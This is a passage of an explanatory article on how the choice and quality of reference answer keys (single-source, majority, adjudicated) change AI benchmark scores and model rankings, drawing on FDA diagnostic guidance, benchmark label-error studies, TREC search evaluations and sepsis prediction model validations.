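# How the Choice of Reference Answers Shapes the Results of AI Evaluations

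## What a reference key is and what a score against it means

In most AI evaluations, a model answers a set of questions and an evaluator compares its answers with a list written beforehand, called the reference key. The result is usually one percentage, the share of questions on which the model and the key agree. People tend to read it as the share the model got right. The two shares are the same if every answer in the key is correct, but many keys contain answers that are wrong, out of date, or more definite than the experts behind them would defend.

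### From item to score

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, a single question or problem. The model answers each item, a grader decides whether the answer matches the one in the key, and the score is the proportion of items that match. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems for testing language models (AI systems that read and write text), is a simple example. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) discusses one of its items: Peter buys 20 popsicles at 25 cents each and four ice cream bars at 50 cents each, and the model must work out how many dollars he paid. The answer in the key is 7. The grader is a short program that checks whether the last number in the model's reply is 7.

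Most language-model benchmarks (published sets of items, each with its key and scoring rule) use exact matching of this sort. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. A second language model did some of the grading in 17.1%, and human raters did some in 13.0%. The builders of a benchmark don't always write its key. In the same review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources, so many keys depend on earlier choices that the new evaluator did not control.

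In programming tests, the reference key is often a set of software checks rather than a list of words or numbers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a problem report from a real software project, and its repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each, and a person or another language model applies it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The human judgements then serve as a small reference key, and they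 can be wrong in all the ways a larger one can.

### Three keys for one question

Evaluators get their reference answers in three main ways, and much can depend on which one they choose. In an invented example, a model is given a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina and must grade the damage as none, mild, moderate or severe. It answers "moderate".

A single-source key takes its answer from one authoritative source, such as an exam board's official answers or a medical record. Here the evaluator looks up the patient's file, where the clinic doctor wrote "mild", and the model scores zero because its answer doesn't match.

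For a majority key, the evaluator sends the photograph to five eye specialists, who grade it without consulting each other. Three choose "moderate", one "mild" and one "severe". The keyed answer is now "moderate", and the model scores one.

An adjudicated key can start from the same five opinions, but the specialists who disagree then discuss the photograph, or another judge decides. Suppose the specialist who chose "severe" points to veins with a beaded outline in two quarters of the retina, a recognised sign of severe disease, and persuades the other four. The keyed answer becomes "severe" and the model's score returns to zero.

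Neither the model nor the eye changed between these results. The procedure used to produce a key does not by itself settle which answer is correct. The three keys may seem to run from worst to best in the order they appear here, but small changes to the story would change that ranking. The clinic doctor may have examined the eye itself under magnification, while the five specialists had only one photograph. Or the beading may have been a flaw in the image, and four of the specialists may have deferred to a confident colleague.

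### Agreement and accuracy

Measured accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the key, and true accuracy is the share that are correct. The two can differ when keyed answers are wrong, and the share of items with a wrong keyed answer is the key error rate. On such an item, a model can lose a point for a right answer. It can also gain a point for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the key, which is called a shared error.

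Medicine uses different terms to mark this distinction. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, recommends terms for manufacturers in its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). It reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the "best available method" for establishing who has a condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If a manufacturer has only a lesser comparison, such as an older test, the FDA recommends calling the same calculations positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparison method's positives that the new test also calls positive, and negative percent agreement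 is the equivalent for negatives.

The FDA illustrates the gap with example results for 220 people. A new test agrees with an imperfect older method on 211 of them, or 95.9%. The agency then adds what a study of this kind normally lacks, the verdict of a reference standard on all 220, which allows a count of who was right:

| | Older method right | Older method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New test right | 204 | 8 |
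| New test wrong | 1 | 7 |

The 211 agreements include seven shared errors, and the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements. Its true accuracy is therefore 212 out of 220, or 96.4%. This is very close to the measured figure only because the seven errors counted as correct nearly cancel the eight correct results counted as errors. The gap is larger between positive percent agreement, which is 40 out of 44, or 90.9%, and sensitivity, which is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%. A manufacturer who reported positive percent agreement as sensitivity would overstate the share of sick people the test finds.

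Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. When the agency quadruples the number of healthy people in its example without changing how accurate either method is, positive percent agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%. The older method wrongly flags some healthy people, and these false positives make up a larger share of its positives when the study includes more healthy people. In another of the agency's examples, two tests each agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches 67.8% of that method's positives and the other 97.6%. The agency discourages manufacturers from describing a test by overall agreement alone. On yes-or-no items, the single average score that many AI benchmarks report is overall agreement.

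Low agreement is no easier to interpret, because a new test will agree poorly with the comparison method whether it is worse or much better. "There is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation," the FDA warns. An evaluator whose model may answer more accurately than the people who wrote the key has the same problem and needs evidence from outside the comparison.

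The agency's convention seems worth having, even though sensitivity in the official sense is still agreement with a comparison that a profession has decided to trust. By the agency's own account, opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what counts as the best available method, and a reference standard can be wrong for a non-negligible share of patients. But the convention requires anyone who reports a number to state whether anyone vouches for the key, which an unqualified "accuracy" on a benchmark leaves out.

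*Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* (Ridhi, Robert and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention in evaluating an AI product that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from a screening project in Bihar, India, and the researchers had no laboratory tests for the bacterium, so they used the radiologists' majority reading as the key. Two radiologists read every X-ray, a third read those on which they disagreed, and none of them saw the AI's output. Under the key, 681 of 1,278 X-rays were positive. The AI flagged 628 of those, a positive percent agreement of 92.2%, and cleared 490 of the other 597, a negative percent agreement of 82.1%. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, Qure.ai, say they chose these terms because a radiologists' majority is not a reference standard. This caution matters most for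 the 107 X-rays that the AI flagged and the majority did not, because some may be false alarms and some may be disease that the radiologists missed, and the study has no way to tell them apart.

The same study shows how much the key can change a result when everything else is fixed. Each patient had both a digital X-ray and a smartphone photograph of the film, and the same panel of radiologists read both. Ridhi and colleagues made one key from the readings of the digital images, another from the readings of the photographs, and a third from all the readings together. The AI's output on the digital images had a negative percent agreement of 82.1% against the first key, 77.6% against the second and 80.9% against the third, a range of 4.5 percentage points.

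### How a key can be at fault

The simplest fault in a reference key is a wrong answer. Medical professionals who reviewed questions for Truong and colleagues found one whose keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise, when it actually rises. Copying can also introduce errors. When researchers scanned a Thai exam from paper, the software confused the Thai numerals for seven and three, which look alike, and corrupted questions that had been correct on paper.

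Other items have several valid answers but a key that accepts only one. Anthropic gives an example from a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the item as written. An unclear question is a different defect, because nobody can tell which answer is right until someone fixes the wording. Some medical items in the benchmarks that Truong and colleagues checked refer to a missing photograph or chart, and others leave out a finding that a doctor would need before choosing an answer.

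A reference answer can be correct when its author writes it and later become outdated. Answers to clinical questions about the "second most common" cause of something are prone to this, since such rankings vary by year, as well as by place and institution. Diagnostic studies run the same risk. The FDA notes that estimates of the same test's sensitivity can differ between studies depending on whether the researchers used an obsolete or a current reference standard.

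The hardest case is real expert disagreement, in which competent people understand the question, have the same information and still choose different answers. In MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical board exams, reviewers found answer options so close that experts would have to debate best practice to choose between them. Rewording can fix an unclear question, but it can't resolve this kind of disagreement. Each expert may also think the others are wrong, whereas an expert would accept any of the answers to an item with several valid ones. Under a working test that Anthropic proposes, an item is good if two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. This is a sensible filter, but an evaluator who applies it strictly will remove the contested questions on which a doctor might most want to know how a model behaves.

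### When the grader is at fault

All of these faults lie in the question or the key, but the grader can also reject a correct answer when both are sound. Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025), a news report on the work of Truong and colleagues, describes a benchmark that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong when the correct answer was "$5". On the question about Peter's popsicles, models likewise got the point for "$7" but not for "$7.00".

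Such trivial mismatches can outnumber the errors in the key. Reviewers working with Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions as one public leaderboard graded them and judged about 30 faulty. Grading caused 93.3% of those faults, while ambiguous wording and wrong keys caused 3.3% each, or about one question apiece. The researchers picked this case because its grading problems were severe, so the proportions will not hold generally. But someone who checked only the questions and the key would have found about two of the 30, because finding grading faults requires reading the models' answers.

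Anthropic reports a larger swing on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader penalised "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…". After repairs, the score was 95%. Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which the model takes actions, so the 53-point rise cannot be attributed to the grading fault alone.

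### How much practice varies

Readers often cannot allow for the kind of key behind a score because they cannot find out what it was. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the published evidence for 36 AI products that analyse eye images and have regulatory approval in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had used 167 datasets to test the products' diagnostic accuracy. One person graded the images in 29 of those datasets (17%), two people in 43 (26%), and three or more in 41 (25%). For the remaining 54, nearly a third, the studies did not report the number of graders.

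Where graders disagreed, teams discussed the image, took a majority vote, regraded until everyone agreed, or asked a senior clinician to decide. Most keys came from people looking at the same image that the AI received, though a few drew on a clinical examination or a more thorough set of photographs. The studies described the graders for 84% of the datasets, but mostly just by profession, and many gave only "trained graders" or "experts" without stating their years of experience. Ong and colleagues point out that experts can disagree about an image and that variation in the standard can affect the performance figures. If two approved products have sensitivities a few points apart, they may therefore differ in quality, or one may have been scored against a more lenient key.

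Some of the studies with a single grader included a second opinion, but only on images where the grader and the AI disagreed. The AI's answers therefore helped determine which answers in the key used to score it were rechecked.

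## How errors in the key change scores and rankings

When the key is wrong, a model loses points for a right answer and gains points for making the same error as the key. A short formula shows how much these two effects change a score in the simplest case.

### The basic formula

Let a stand for a model's true accuracy and e for the key error rate. Let r be the chance that, when the model gets a wrongly keyed item wrong, it picks the very answer in the key. The model can earn a point in two ways. It can be right where the key is right, which happens on a share a(1 − e) of the items, or it can make the same mistake as the key, which happens on a share e(1 − a)r. Measured accuracy, A, is the sum:

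A = a(1 − e) + e(1 − a)r

Multiplying the shares in this way assumes that the model is just as likely to be right on a wrongly keyed item as on any other. This assumption can fail in practice, because a question that confuses the person writing the key may well confuse the model too.

Suppose a model answers 95% of four-option items correctly and is scored against a key with 10% of its answers wrong. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, r is 1/3. The first term is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the second is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.002, so A ≈ 0.857. The faulty key lowers the model's score by more than nine points, and shared errors raise it by less than a fifth of a point. A model that made no mistakes would score 0.90, the score ceiling, which always equals 1 − e.

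A model that guesses at random still scores 25% on these items, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong keyed answer as a right one. With the faulty key, scores therefore range from 25% for guessing to 90% for a perfect model, instead of from 25% to 100%. The faulty key multiplies every gap between models by the same factor, 1 − e(1 + r), which is about 0.87 here. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 92% score 85.7% and 83.1%, so a gap of 3 points becomes 2.6.

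The models stay in the same order if r is the same for all of them. When r is zero, for example, every model is marked wrong on the wrongly keyed items, even if its answers are correct, so the ranking depends only on the other 90% of the benchmark. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, the order would hold until three-quarters of the key was wrong.

Differences in r, the rate at which a model's errors on wrongly keyed items match the key, have little effect as long as each model is as accurate on those items as on the rest. Suppose 10% of the key is wrong and a model with 90% true accuracy picks the keyed answer every time it errs on a wrongly keyed item. It can outscore a more accurate model that never picks the keyed answer on those items only if the gap in true accuracy is less than about 1.1 percentage points.

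### Failures that belong to the key

A key error rate of 5% hardly matters when models fail half the items, but it greatly distorts the results when they fail few. On a test with open-ended numerical answers, a wrong reply will almost never match a wrong key, so r can be taken as zero. If the model's true accuracy a is 0.95 and the key's error rate e is 0.05, measured accuracy is 90.25% and the evaluator records failures on 9.75% of the items. These include all the wrongly keyed items, which make up 5% of the test and so account for about 51% of the recorded failures. The model answered almost all of those items correctly. On the rest, 0.25% of the test, the model and the key gave different wrong answers.

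The table keeps e at 0.05 and r at zero and varies the model.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Recorded failures | Share of failures on wrongly keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.00% | 24.00% | 21% |
| 90% | 85.50% | 14.50% | 34% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 9.75% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.05% | 5.95% | 84% |

A developer who reads through the strongest model's failures to find its weaknesses will mostly find errors in the key. These errors also make progress look slower than it is. Raising true accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the model's mistakes, but recorded failures fall by only about two-fifths.

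### When the model and the key share mistakes

So far, errors in the key have lowered scores without affecting the ranking. That changes if one model is especially likely to be wrong on the items where the key is wrong. In the following invented example, the key is wrong on 10% of the items.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on well-keyed items | 96% | 95% |
| Right on wrongly keyed items | 96% | 40% |
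| Matches the key on wrongly keyed items | 0% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 86.4% | 91.5% |

Model X is 6.5 points more accurate than Model Y but scores 5.1 points lower. Model Y scores above 90%, the highest score a model could get by answering correctly. If an evaluator has a good estimate of the key's error rate, a score above this ceiling is a strong sign that the model shares errors with the key.

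Without the independence assumption, the formula becomes A = c(1 − e) + se, where c is the model's accuracy on correctly keyed items and s is the share of wrongly keyed items on which it gives the keyed answer. The score does not depend on how often the model is right on the wrongly keyed items. The ranking in the example would also reverse at a rate far below 60%. Model X leads by one point on the 90% of items that are correctly keyed, and Model Y cancels that lead once it matches 9% of the wrong answers in the key.

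A model can pick up the key's errors from people or documents that make the same errors, or by memorising a published key. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and found 47% of the TruthfulQA items.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Real models' mistakes are probably less evenly spread than r = 1/3 implies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. When two models' answers both differed from the key, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more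 often in these cases, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This evidence concerns pairs of models, so it bears on r only if the people who write keys are drawn to the same wrong answers as the models. It may also overstate how often models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the benchmark's key to identify errors, so where the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option items and make their mistakes independently, and the key is wrong on 5% of items. Among the items where both models are marked wrong, they will give the same answer 55% of the time, although when both are actually wrong, their answers match only a third of the time. If both models are right on 95% of items, the 55% rises to 91%. Errors in the key could therefore account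 for some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured, and for some of its rise with accuracy.

One item in the same data asks how a court would rule on a law that requires new candidates to collect five times as many signatures as those who have run before. The key's answer is D. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* reports a solve rate of 0% across the 71 models, and five of the six answers it shows are B. Either the models share a mistake about constitutional law or the key is wrong, and the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

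Kim and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of how shared errors affect scores. They scored models against a key made from another model's answers, then compared the results with scores against the benchmark's own key. Each model-written key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that wrote it, because the two often made the same mistakes. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Models from the same company or family as the key's writer sometimes gained the most. An evaluator who uses a model-written key will therefore have trouble recognising models better than the one that wrote it.

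### Changing the judges in search evaluation

Researchers who build search engines faced the problem of unreliable keys long before language models. Their key is a set of relevance judgements. For each query, a person reads the documents that search systems have retrieved and marks the relevant ones. People disagree widely about relevance. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) investigated whether this disagreement changes which system scores higher. It used test material from TREC, a series of workshops in which research groups run their systems on the same queries and documents.

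Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes a test that used three independent sets of judgements for each of 48 search topics. Voorhees scored and ranked every system using different combinations of these judgements, then compared the rankings. TREC's slide *Consistency* gives the average Kendall correlation between rankings as 0.938. The correlation is 1 when every pair of systems is in the same order in both rankings, and 0.938 means that about 3% of pairs swap places on average. The result was similar for other queries, measures and kinds of assessor, and for both group and individual opinions.

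TREC's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes how evaluators of question-answering systems sampled about 100,000 answer keys, each using one judge's verdict per question, and also had an adjudicated key. TREC's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average correlation of 0.956 between a single-judge ranking and the adjudicated one, so about 2% of pairs of systems changed order. Adjudication would have made little difference to an evaluator who only wanted to know which system was better.

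These results fit the arithmetic, because an assessor who is strict about a topic is strict with every system, which lowers all the scores together. Since absolute scores change with the assessor, Voorhees treats them as meaningless on their own and trusts only comparisons within one collection. In the same slides, she warns that bias is much worse than missing judgements, and recommends a small fair set over a large one that may favour some systems.

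But the systems that Voorhees compared dated from the 1990s and could not have learned from the judgements used to score them. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the study on a 2019 collection that developers had since used heavily. Eight academics in the field judged documents for 43 queries on a four-level scale, with two academics assigned to each query. They agreed poorly with the original assessors, partly because the queries came without explanation. For example, it was unclear whether someone searching for "dog day afternoon meaning" meant the phrase or the film.

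The overall ranking again changed little, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90. Most of the exceptions were among the newest systems. Those that used large language models, or had been trained to imitate them, moved the most, and some ranked lower under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues had suspected that repeatedly tuning systems on one collection fits them to the opinions of its assessors. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it. They attributed the fall of one GPT-4o system instead to its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the documents.

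They also measured a ceiling on scores by treating the new annotators as if they were search systems. They ranked the documents by the annotators' grades and scored these rankings against the original judgements. The best ranking scored 0.81 out of 1, and the leading automatic systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scores well above 0.81 on this collection may be predicting the original assessors' tastes better than other competent people can.

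### Correcting the labels of image benchmarks

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged items whose label conflicted with a trained model's prediction. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. Across the ten sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images and agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of them.

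Northcutt and colleagues then re-scored 34 ImageNet models with the corrected labels, and the order hardly changed. Big reversals occurred only within the 1,428 corrected images. On those, the large model NASNet came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The large models had been reproducing the original labelling mistakes. These images made up only 2.9% of the test, too few to change the overall ranking. The researchers calculate that if the share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels, but the original labels would still favour ResNet-50.

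ResNet-50's rise from 20th to 2nd on the corrected ImageNet images is partly a result of how those images were selected. The algorithm that flagged the images used a ResNet-50, and an image entered the corrected set only if workers preferred the algorithm's suggestion to the original label. The closely related ResNet-18 may have benefited from this selection too.

The ranking on ImageNet stayed stable when Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, but they corrected only a small part of the errors, so nobody can infer from this what a full correction would do. Experts who examined 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged judged 16% of them mislabelled, mostly because more than one label applied. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true error rate in ImageNet is closer to 20% than to 6%.

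### Removing badly written questions

Balepur and colleagues used AI judges to check multiple-choice items against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exams. They then removed every item that broke two or more rules and ranked ten language models again. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet moved from second to fourth. No model moved by more than two places. The old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.927, another measure of similarity on which 1 means the rankings are identical.

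Dropping items at random also changes rankings a little, so Balepur and colleagues repeated the exercise with random removals of the same size. The correlation was then 0.986, and statistical tests confirmed that the writing flaws had a larger effect than chance. But the random removals also put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the flaws account for only part of the movement. The researchers had tried 23 models as judges and chosen the best one for each rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with human annotators on writing errors, so the model that rose to first place may have helped decide which questions stayed in the test.

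The most common violations were unclear wording and implausible wrong options. An item can break several rules and still have a correct key, so the experiment shows how sensitive a close ranking is to item quality in general. The top four models began within two points of each other, so small changes in their scores were enough to reorder them.

### Flipping labels at random

Researchers can use a simulation to test a ranking without correcting the key. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 37 models comply with disguised harmful requests from ten countries, and how often they notice a cultural taboo hidden in an ordinary task. The language model GPT-5.2 judged each response. Human annotators agreed with it on 82.9% of 700 responses to harmful requests, so roughly one label in six was open to doubt.

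The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which they flipped labels at random, at rates based on the disagreement they had observed. The rankings barely changed, with average Spearman correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. This is expected when errors affect all models alike. Among the ten leading models in the study, average compliance with harmful requests ranged from 2.8% to 98.8%. If 17.1% of the labels were flipped in each direction, those two averages would become 18.9% and 82.1%. With scores spread this widely, the ranking can withstand a lot of random error.

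Choi and colleagues state that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias, and their data give some reason to worry about it. They had two other models, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, judge some of the same responses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two models reached 0.84 with each other on harmful requests, but only 0.59 and 0.69 with the human annotators. Independent random errors would not produce this pattern. The two models seem to apply a similar standard for harmful compliance, one that differs from the annotators', although with one annotator per country some of the difference could be human error. The simulations used random flips, so they did not test the effect of systematic bias, the more dangerous kind of error.

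### How large a lead has to be

An evaluator can use the key's error rate alone to judge roughly whether a ranking is safe. If a fraction e of the key's answers are wrong, a model's score can differ from its true accuracy by at most e in either direction, so no pattern of shared errors can reverse a lead of more than 2e. At the average error rate of 3.3% that Northcutt and colleagues found, a lead of more than 6.6 points is safe. Two points separated the first and fourth models in the study by Balepur and colleagues, so a key with 1% of its answers wrong could in principle have reversed their order.

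The same reasoning applies to a grader's mistakes. If the judge in XL-SafetyBench is wrong on 17.1% of each model's responses, the ranking of two models is certain only when their scores differ by more than 34 points. Claude-4.5-Sonnet complied with 2.8% of the harmful requests and GPT-5.4 with 47.1%, so their order is certain. Gemini-3.1-Pro, at 43.4%, may or may not be safer than GPT-5.4.

This is a worst case, in which one model matches every error in the key and the other answers those items correctly. Most real comparisons will be much less extreme, and the search studies show that rankings can be stable even when assessors agree poorly. A small lead is credible if the models match the key's errors about equally often. That is a reasonable assumption for systems built in the same way without access to the key, but a poor one when developers have spent years tuning one of them on the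 benchmark, or when one comes from the same company as the model that wrote the key.

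## Taking answers from a single authoritative source

To judge whether errors in the answer key could explain one model's lead over another, an evaluator needs an estimate of the key's error rate. A single-source key seldom comes with one, because nobody else has checked its answers, and evaluators tend to rely on the authority's reputation instead. Such keys are popular for good reasons. The answers already exist, so they cost little, and they usually come from people with no stake in the model's score. Anyone who doubts an answer can often trace it to a document.

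A single-source key can fail because the authority is wrong, because someone copies or reads its answer incorrectly, or because a correct, accurately copied answer addresses a different question from the one in the evaluation. For example, a billing record can correctly show that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it does not establish whether the patient had it. This last kind of fault is the hardest to notice because every entry in the key will match its source.

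### Exams, textbooks and guidelines

Exam boards write official answers to decide which candidates pass. These answers suit evaluators because people have already taken the exam, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. Candidates who lose marks also have a reason to challenge bad questions, though some wrong answers survive. People who turn exams into benchmarks add copying errors, as in the scanned Thai exam and parts of MMLU.

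An exam answer may be right only for the question as the exam wrote it. When a multiple-choice medical question asks for the best next treatment, the correct answer is the best of the listed options. If an evaluator removes the options to make the test harder, a model that names a better, unlisted treatment is marked wrong.

Textbooks are meant to teach, and medical societies write guidelines to steer the treatment of typical patients. Both are easy to trace, and a guideline often cites the trials behind a recommendation. But an answer key taken from a guideline measures whether the model follows that guideline. Societies in two countries may recommend different drugs for the same condition, so whether an answer is right can depend on the country. A good doctor may also depart from the standard advice for a patient with a second illness, which would be marked as an error under the key. Societies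 also revise their guidelines, which leaves old keys out of date.

### Billing records and the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes to patients' stays largely to get paid. The codes cover every patient and cost the evaluator almost nothing, but hospitals' reasons for assigning them can change even when the patients don't. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is an example. *Sepsis in silico* describes how US hospitals coded more and more sepsis in the years before 2017, while codes for the infections that usually cause it stayed level or fell. Greater awareness and financial incentives may have driven the rise.

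Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems used at the time, offers a model that warns clinicians of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For their reference answers, Epic's developers used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Clinicians want a warning for the cases they would otherwise miss. The university's researchers objected that these reference answers include only the cases clinicians recognised, dated to when they recognised them.

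In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine using a different answer key. The key combined surveillance criteria from the CDC, the US public health agency, with diagnosis codes that counted only if signs of inflammation and organ failure appeared within six hours of each other. The researchers also left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of those alerts was right.

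Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition of sepsis and its onset. But the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the definition, because the patients and hospitals also differed.

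*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's output with three established definitions of sepsis, changing only the reference answers. The researchers used the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each health system trains on its own records. They ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system, and clinicians did not see the scores.

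| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The same predictions for the same patients have an AUC of 0.85 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a range of 0.82 to 0.92 for this version of the model across four US health systems, so changing the definition can affect the AUC about as much as changing the health system.

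Although the model was trained on Sepsis-3, it separated the SEP-1 cases best. But its area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the share of its alerts that are right, was highest for Sepsis-3, at 0.24, compared with 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for the Adult Sepsis Event. This is partly because alerts are more likely to be right under a definition that counts more visits as sepsis.

None of these definitions is a neutral standard for checking the others. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* gives the CDC's definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, a sensitivity of 70%, which means the definition misses about three in ten cases. Two of its criteria for organ failure also depend on the treatment a patient received, so the count over-represents people who were eligible for aggressive care. An evaluator who replaces billing codes with these criteria gets reference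 answers that reflect the patient's condition more closely, but clinicians' decisions still affect those answers.

The timing of those decisions can matter as much as the diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. In Dutta and colleagues' own data, the second version kept most of its accuracy under similar restrictions, except for a cut-off at the first order for a lactic acid test, which lowered the AUC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

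### Biopsies, operations and later scans

A biopsy, an operation or a more detailed scan can confirm what a doctor suspected from an image. When evaluators use the results as reference answers, those answers do not depend on anyone's reading of the original image. They can still be wrong, for instance when a biopsy needle misses the tumour. Doctors order these procedures to decide on treatment, so results exist only for patients whose doctors thought the procedure worthwhile. These patients are often sicker than the people on whom a hospital would use the model.

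A confirming test may also show things that no one could have seen in the image given to the model. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* describes an AI that reads chest X-rays from health screening. The answer key came mainly from CT scans, which show the chest in far more detail, and 618 people had an abnormality that called for follow-up. Three radiologists reviewed those people's X-rays and found the abnormality visible in 405 and clearly visible in 227. The AI's AUC was 0.77 against the CT-based key and 0.87 against the key of clearly visible abnormalities. The higher figure is the fairer measure of how well the AI reads X-rays, but the lower one is more relevant to a patient who wants to know whether a clear result means healthy lungs.

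*Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (Shah, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) also scored one AI against two standards. The study was mainly about a method of group decision-making, but the researchers also ran an AI on the same 36 knee MRI scans to detect damage to the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. The clinical standard was what a surgeon recorded during arthroscopy, an operation with a small camera inside the knee. The radiological standard was the reading of the study's most senior radiologist. The AI's kappa was 0.10 against the surgeon and 0.15 against the radiologist.

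Kappa measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both sides gave each answer as often as they actually did, but without looking at the scans. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a simpler version of the knee task, for example, the only question is whether the meniscus has any damage. The sensitivity and specificity that Shah and colleagues report imply that the AI flagged 34 of the 36 knees, including every knee that either standard counted as damaged.

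| | Surgeon | Senior radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Knees with damage | 21 | 28 |
| False alarms by the AI | 13 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 23 of 36 (64%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Chance agreement | 57% | 75% |
| Kappa for this yes-or-no question | 0.15 | 0.34 |

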